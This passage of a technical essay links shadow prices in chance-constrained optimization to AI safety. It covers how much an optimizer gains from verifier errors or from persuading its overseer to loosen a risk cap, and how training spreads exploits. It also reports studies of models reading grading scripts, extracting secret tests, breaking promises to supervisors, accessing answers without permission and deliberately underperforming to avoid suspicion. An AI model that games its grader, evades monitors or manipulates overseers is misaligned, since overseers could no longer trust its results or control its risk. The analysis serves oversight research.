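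Blau's example started a long dispute. Charnes and Cooper (1975), in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in “Stochastic Programming” and Bayesian Decision Analysis*, denied that chance-constrained programming, which they had founded, faced a dilemma. They separated Blau's two claims, that perfect information is worth less than sample information and that both have negative value. They also complained that Blau only hinted at the wider philosophical objections.

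Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1981), in *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming*, broadened the criticism by comparing chance constraints with *recourse* models, in which the planner can correct a decision after the uncertainty resolves and pays an explicit cost for doing so. Their argument relies on a distinction between mathematical and economic equivalence. In the example of the three plans, a charge of 200 and a cap of 1% both select plan B, so the two problems have the same solution. But they represent different preferences, and their solutions differ once rewards double. Hogan, Morris and Thompson found little evidence that people who applied chance constraints had taken the necessary care, and they called the method "seriously deficient as a modeling technique".

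Charnes and Cooper replied in *Response to “Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming”* (1983) that their critics had based a general condemnation on one simple, artificial example and had analysed even that example wrongly.

Others tried to reconcile the two sides. Jagannathan (1985), in *Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models*, introduced a utility function under which information never has negative value. LaValle (1987), in *Response to “Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models”*, objected that the utility-function problem is not equivalent to the chance-constrained problem, so this result does not refute Blau. Nau (1987), in *Blau's Dilemma Revisited*, used a numerical example to show how hard it is to explain the value of information within chance-constrained programming.

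LaValle's objection is correct for the bridge. Subtracting 200 times the probability of harm from the reward makes the inspection valuable, but it replaces the cap with a charge, and the designer then has to justify the number 200. Blau's anomaly means that the reward under a cap is a bad measure of what an inspection, a test or a better sensor is worth, though a cap can still be useful for choosing a plan from fixed information.

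In climate policy, a target of keeping warming below 2°C with a probability of 65% is a 35% cap on the probability of exceeding 2°C. In *Operationalizing climate targets under learning*, Neubersch, Held and Otto (2014) note that future climate information can have a negative value when policy minimizes the cost of meeting such a target, and that the target can become impossible to meet if the climate turns out to be more sensitive than expected. They therefore use *cost-risk analysis*, which weighs the cost of cutting emissions against the risk of exceeding the target. They find that knowing the climate's response for certain could save up to a third of the cost of meeting the target, or hundreds of billions of euros a year.

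Analysts can infer the price of risk needed for the trade-off from the target itself, then compare it with estimates of the damage. *New Study Combines Target and Cost-Risk Trade-off based Approaches for Decision Making* (University of Hamburg, 2026) describes a study that does this for a 65% chance of meeting the 2°C target. Its damage estimates cover agriculture, labour productivity and human health, and they account for 58% of the risk that the target implies. The estimates leave out every other kind of damage, so the remaining 42% may shrink as researchers add to them, but it could also mean that the target is stricter than the damage justifies.

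## What the price says about a more capable optimizer

The shadow price λ measures how much reward a system gains when some of its risk falls outside the cap, which matters for safety. A more capable system can have a lower price, and a high price doesn't by itself make a system try to change its cap or mislead its verifier.

### What a verifier's error is worth

Under a 2% cap, the system with three plans earns 17.33 by mixing plans B and C, and λ is 133.3. If the overseer raises the cap to 2.5%, the reward rises to 18, a gain of 0.67, or λ × 0.005. The system gains the same amount under the 2% cap if the verifier understates the risks of B and C by half a percentage point each, or if the designer forgot to count outcomes that add half a percentage point to each plan's probability of harm. The real probability of harm is 2.5% in all three cases, but the overseer agreed to it only in the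 first.

More generally, suppose that the verifier reports P(π) − e(π) instead of P(π), where e(π) is a small error. The envelope argument behind V′(δ) = λ then gives a gain of about

λ × e(π*),

where π* is the policy that the system would choose with an accurate verifier. If the verifier understates only plan C's risk by half a point, the average error is 0.17 points, because the system follows C a third of the time. The formula predicts a gain of 0.22. The actual gain is 0.27, because the system also starts to use C more often.

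This holds only for small errors. Suppose plan M has a reward of 30 and a harm probability of 20%. With an accurate verifier, the system never uses M under a 2% cap, so e(π*) doesn't include any error on M. But if the verifier puts M's risk at 1%, the system switches to M entirely. It gains 12.67 units of reward, and the real probability of harm is ten times the cap.

Large errors become more of a problem as a system searches through more plans. If a verifier wrongly passes 1% of dangerous plans, independently of one another, a system that tries ten of them has about a 10% chance of finding one that passes. With a hundred, the chance is about 63%. This chance depends on how many plans the system can try and how often the verifier is wrong, not on λ.

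The monitor that Solko-Breslin and colleagues built for AI agents depends on the assumption that an attacker who knows the policy and the tools' failure rates still can't affect when the tools fail. They leave the testing of this assumption to others. To bound the failure rate of a tool, such as a detector of personal data, an engineer runs it on a representative set of examples. If it never fails in 300 trials, for example, the upper bound at 95% confidence is about 1%. An agent that rewords a blocked message until the detector misses the problem would break the assumption without any attacker. The monitor also gives the agent feedback after each block, which helps it recover from honest mistakes but would also help it find a wording that the detector misses.

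### More capability can raise or lower the price

A more capable system has more plans to choose from. The frontier V(δ) can't fall when the system gains a plan, because every old plan is still available. Its slope can change in either direction. Here are two possible additions to the three plans, under a 2% cap:

| Plans available | Best policy | Reward V | Price λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | B 2/3, C 1/3 | 17.33 | 133.3 |
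| A, B, C and G (reward 19, no harm) | G 1/2, C 1/2 | 19.50 | 25 |
| A, B, C and K (reward 40, 4% harm) | A 1/2, K 1/2 | 25.00 | 750 |
| A, B, C, G and K | G 1/2, K 1/2 | 29.50 | 525 |

Plan G makes risk less valuable, because the system can now earn almost as much without it. Plan K makes risk more valuable. If g(δ) is the amount by which new plans raise the frontier at each cap, then

new λ = old λ + g′(δ),

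wherever both frontiers are smooth. The price rises if the new plans would help more under a slightly looser cap, and falls if they would help less.

The same discovery can raise the price at one cap and lower it at another. Suppose a weak system has found only plans A and C. Its frontier is a straight line, so the price is 250 at every cap up to 4%. When the system discovers plan B, the price rises to 600 under a 0.5% cap and falls to 133.3 under a 2% cap.

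Capability can also mean greater precision. For the vehicle on the cliff, the price under a fixed cap is proportional to σ, the spread of its position errors, so better steering that halves σ also halves the price. If a faster engine then doubles the loss from each centimetre of margin, the price returns to its original value, although both the steering and the engine have improved.

There is one useful upper limit. When the frontier is concave, the global bound applied to a cap of zero gives

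λδ ≤ V(δ) − V(0).

A system has a low price if it can earn nearly all of its reward without any risk, or if it is too weak to make use of risk. A price of zero could therefore mean that the system does its task perfectly and safely, or that it can't find a dangerous action that would help.

### Comparing prices between systems

The price also depends on the unit of reward, so comparing λ across systems requires a measure that doesn't. One candidate is

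λδ/V(δ),

the percentage by which reward rises when the cap loosens by 1% of its current value. (Economists call such a ratio an elasticity.) For the three plans under a 2% cap it is 133.3 × 0.02/17.33, or 0.154. Loosening the cap by a tenth, to 2.2%, raises the reward by about 1.5%. The same product λδ gives the value of a proportional error by the verifier. If the verifier understates every risk by 10%, the gain is about a tenth of λδ, or 0.27.

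If the designer can put a cost H on the harm, λ/H is another option. Suppose that harm costs 500 in the original unit:

| System, under a 2% cap | λ | λδ/V | λ/H |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 133.3 | 0.154 | 0.27 |
| The same, with reward in a unit half as large | 266.7 | 0.154 | 0.27 |
| The same, with 100 added to every reward | 133.3 | 0.023 | 0.27 |
| With plan G added | 25 | 0.026 | 0.05 |
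| With plan K added | 750 | 0.600 | 1.50 |

As the third row shows, adding 100 to every reward cuts the elasticity by 85% without changing what the system does. This is a weakness because many rewards have no natural zero. If reward is the negative of a loss, V is negative and the elasticity is hard to interpret. Dividing λδ by V(δ) − V(0) instead solves this, since any added constant cancels, but the resulting ratio measures how quickly the returns to risk diminish, not how large they are. It is 0.36 for the original plans and exactly 1 with either G or K.

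λ/H avoids both problems, and a value of 1 marks the right cap, but the designer has to know H.

### What "pressure" can mean

When people say that an optimizer puts pressure on its cap, they may mean the slope of the frontier, λ. This slope is a property of the available plans and their rewards, so it would be the same even if nobody ever switched the system on.

They may instead mean that the system will choose a plan that uses the whole allowance. The size of λ makes no difference here, because an exact optimizer will use the last of the allowance for even a tiny gain. In the table of new plans, the price ranges from 25 to 750, but the best policy has a harm probability of exactly 2% in every row.

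Or they may mean that the system will try to change the cap, influence the overseer or fool the verifier. This doesn't follow from the optimization problem in the first section, where δ is a fixed number and P is a fixed function, so no plan can affect either. Such behaviour can be optimal only if the system has actions that affect the overseer or the verifier, and the resulting gain counts in its objective.

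Suppose that the system can spend c units of reward on persuading its overseer to raise the cap by ε. The attempt succeeds with probability q, and the new cap applies to n later runs. If the objective counts the reward from those runs, the attempt is worth about

qnλε − c.

With c = 1, q = 30%, ε = half a percentage point and n = 10, the original system gains 1 unit from trying. With plan G it loses 0.63, and with plan K it gains 10.25. So λ affects this kind of pressure, but it is only one of several factors. If the system can't reach the people who set the cap, q is zero. If its objective covers only the current run, n is zero. In either case the attempt loses 1 unit whatever the price is.

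A designer can work on these other factors directly. Bengio and colleagues do so for their verifier, a predictor that estimates the probability of specific harms. They want its training to be "consequence-invariant", meaning that the effects of its deployed answers never influence its training. This excludes reinforcement learning with a reward that would make the predictor prefer some future states of the world to others. A predictor trained this way should have no preference about whether an agent's plan goes ahead.

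The agent whose plans the predictor checks may still have an incentive to exploit the predictor's errors. Bengio and colleagues' safety argument doesn't cover honest mistakes, which result from too little data or computing power. Their guarantee is also relative to what the predictor could ideally infer from its data, which may differ from the truth. The agent would therefore still gain λ times any honest error on its chosen plan. Bengio and colleagues also give only requirements, not a finished algorithm, for an important stage of the design, which separates facts from people's claims.

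### Do trained models act on their graders?

Today's AI models do not exactly optimize a written objective. Developers train them by *reinforcement learning*, which makes outputs more likely if a *grader*, usually an automated one, gives them high scores. This can produce a model that has useful habits and no interest in the grader, or a *reward-seeker*, which works out what the grader will score highly and does that. The two are hard to tell apart because they behave the same way whenever the grader rewards what the developer intended.

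Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They train two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of code and the users prefer another. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. If each copy then writes code in the style its supposed grader prefers, the model is sensitive to what it believes the grader wants. Stating the preferences in the prompt would be simpler, but a capable model may recognize that as a test.

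The first test of the method used three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right target in nearly all comparisons. The exception was the version trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader in three of four test environments. The unmodified model already leaned towards the grader, so the training may have been too weak.

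The main experiment used four *checkpoints*, which are copies of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a training run. The run aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. For each checkpoint, Højmark and colleagues trained 36 models, covering three coding styles and every pair among four authorities, and tested them on 14 coding tasks. Models trained from later checkpoints tended to side with the grader more against each of the other authorities. Preferences between authorities changed comparatively little when the grader wasn't involved, which makes it less likely that later checkpoints were just better at absorbing documents. But the trend was not uniform, and the evidence was mixed on two of the four main tasks.

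Another test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then could finish its task only by breaking that promise. The documents described the grader as rewarding either task completion or honesty, and OpenAI's leadership as wanting the other.

| Checkpoint | Promises broken if the grader wants completion | Promises broken if the grader wants honesty | Ratio of the odds |
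|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so believing that the grader rewards completion changed little. When the model believed that the grader rewards honesty, it mostly kept its promise. Its honesty therefore depended on what it thought would score well. A second task, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

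Models that had learned to cheat on tests were even more sensitive to the grader's preferred style. The average shift towards that style was 33 percentage points in the unmodified gpt-oss-120b and 86 in a version trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 to 15 points, so the size of the effect varies a lot between models.

The effect may not appear in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not replicate the effect. This is one training-course project on one model, but it shows that reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model detectably more sensitive to its grader.

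There is also evidence that models act on the verifier itself. Højmark and colleagues describe a test by the evaluator METR in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about the secret tests. They also report that o3 checkpoints searched for or read the grading script in up to a third of runs in some environments. In another case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos accessed the correct answers without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* lists more ordinary examples, such as writing the expected test results directly into a program, and describes this misalignment as still somewhat incoherent.

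So some real systems do take the kind of action that the formula qnλε − c describes, but these studies don't show that the formula predicts how often. Højmark and colleagues changed which behaviour the model believed the grader rewarded, not how much reward was at stake, and no task had a cap on harm probability. They also limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. A model could break a promise just as often for 0.1 units of reward as for 10, in which case λ would not help predict its behaviour.

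### How training spreads a habit

A habit of exploiting the verifier can become more common in training even if the model never calculates whether it pays. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with an equation from evolutionary biology. It is called the Price equation after George Price and has nothing to do with shadow prices. For a trait that one can read off from the output alone, it states that

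change in the trait's average level = Cov(ω, s).

Here s is the trait's score for an output, ω is the factor by which a training step multiplies that output's probability, and Cov is their covariance, which is positive if s and ω tend to be high together. A trait can therefore spread even if it isn't rewarded itself, as long as it tends to occur in outputs that are rewarded.

To test this, Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint about the answer, and the model earned a reward only for being correct. Each run had 100 training steps, with 16 new questions per step and eight answers per question. The test used 512 questions with wrong hints. Models whose training hints had been right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. A random guess among four options is right 25%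 of the time, so a model that is bad at arithmetic scores much better in training by following hints that are right at least half the time. The equation tracked the change closely, though the model was very small and had an obvious shortcut.

In a simple case, the equation can be linked to λ. Suppose that a fraction p of a model's outputs exploit an error in the verifier, that these outputs earn λε more than the others, and that a training step multiplies each output's probability by 1 + η(R − R̄), where R is its reward, R̄ the average reward and η a small step size. The covariance is then

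ηp(1 − p)λε.

With η at 0.1 and λε at 0.67, as in the three-plan example, one step raises the exploit's frequency from 1% to about 1.07%. If half of all outputs already use the exploit, one step at the same price adds 1.7 percentage points, about 25 times as much. If no output uses it, training can't reinforce it, however high λ is. A more capable model may happen to find an exploit more often, which raises p and speeds up the spread even if the model's price is lower. A verifier that catches the exploit during training removes the extra reward, so the exploit's frequency stops growing.

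The variety of the training tasks may also matter. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when training favours reasoning about reward over habits that earn reward without such reasoning. It hypothesises that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely, presumably because a habit learned for one task is of little use in the next. In the toy model, even a very rare tendency to seek reward comes to dominate if the training is diverse enough. How far this applies to real training is an open question. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, takes a step towards measuring this. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and tests it on several training pipelines. The aim is to find which pressures produce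 misaligned traits, so that developers can change those pressures instead of correcting the behaviour afterwards.

Developers could also train a language model under an explicit cap and record the multiplier, though they would need to interpret it carefully. The optimizer subject to the price would be the training algorithm, and the finished model may contain nothing that corresponds to λ. A rising multiplier could also be mistaken for growing pressure when it reflects only accumulated violations, as with the overloaded cable.

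A direct test of whether λ predicts behaviour would keep the model and the verifier the same and vary how much reward extra risk brings, for example from 25 to 750 per unit of probability, as in the table of new plans. One could then count how often the model tries to get around the verifier. If attempts become more frequent as λε rises above what the model loses by trying, the shadow price is a useful warning sign for that model. If they are equally frequent at every shadow price, the overseer learns more from counting attempts than from computing λ.
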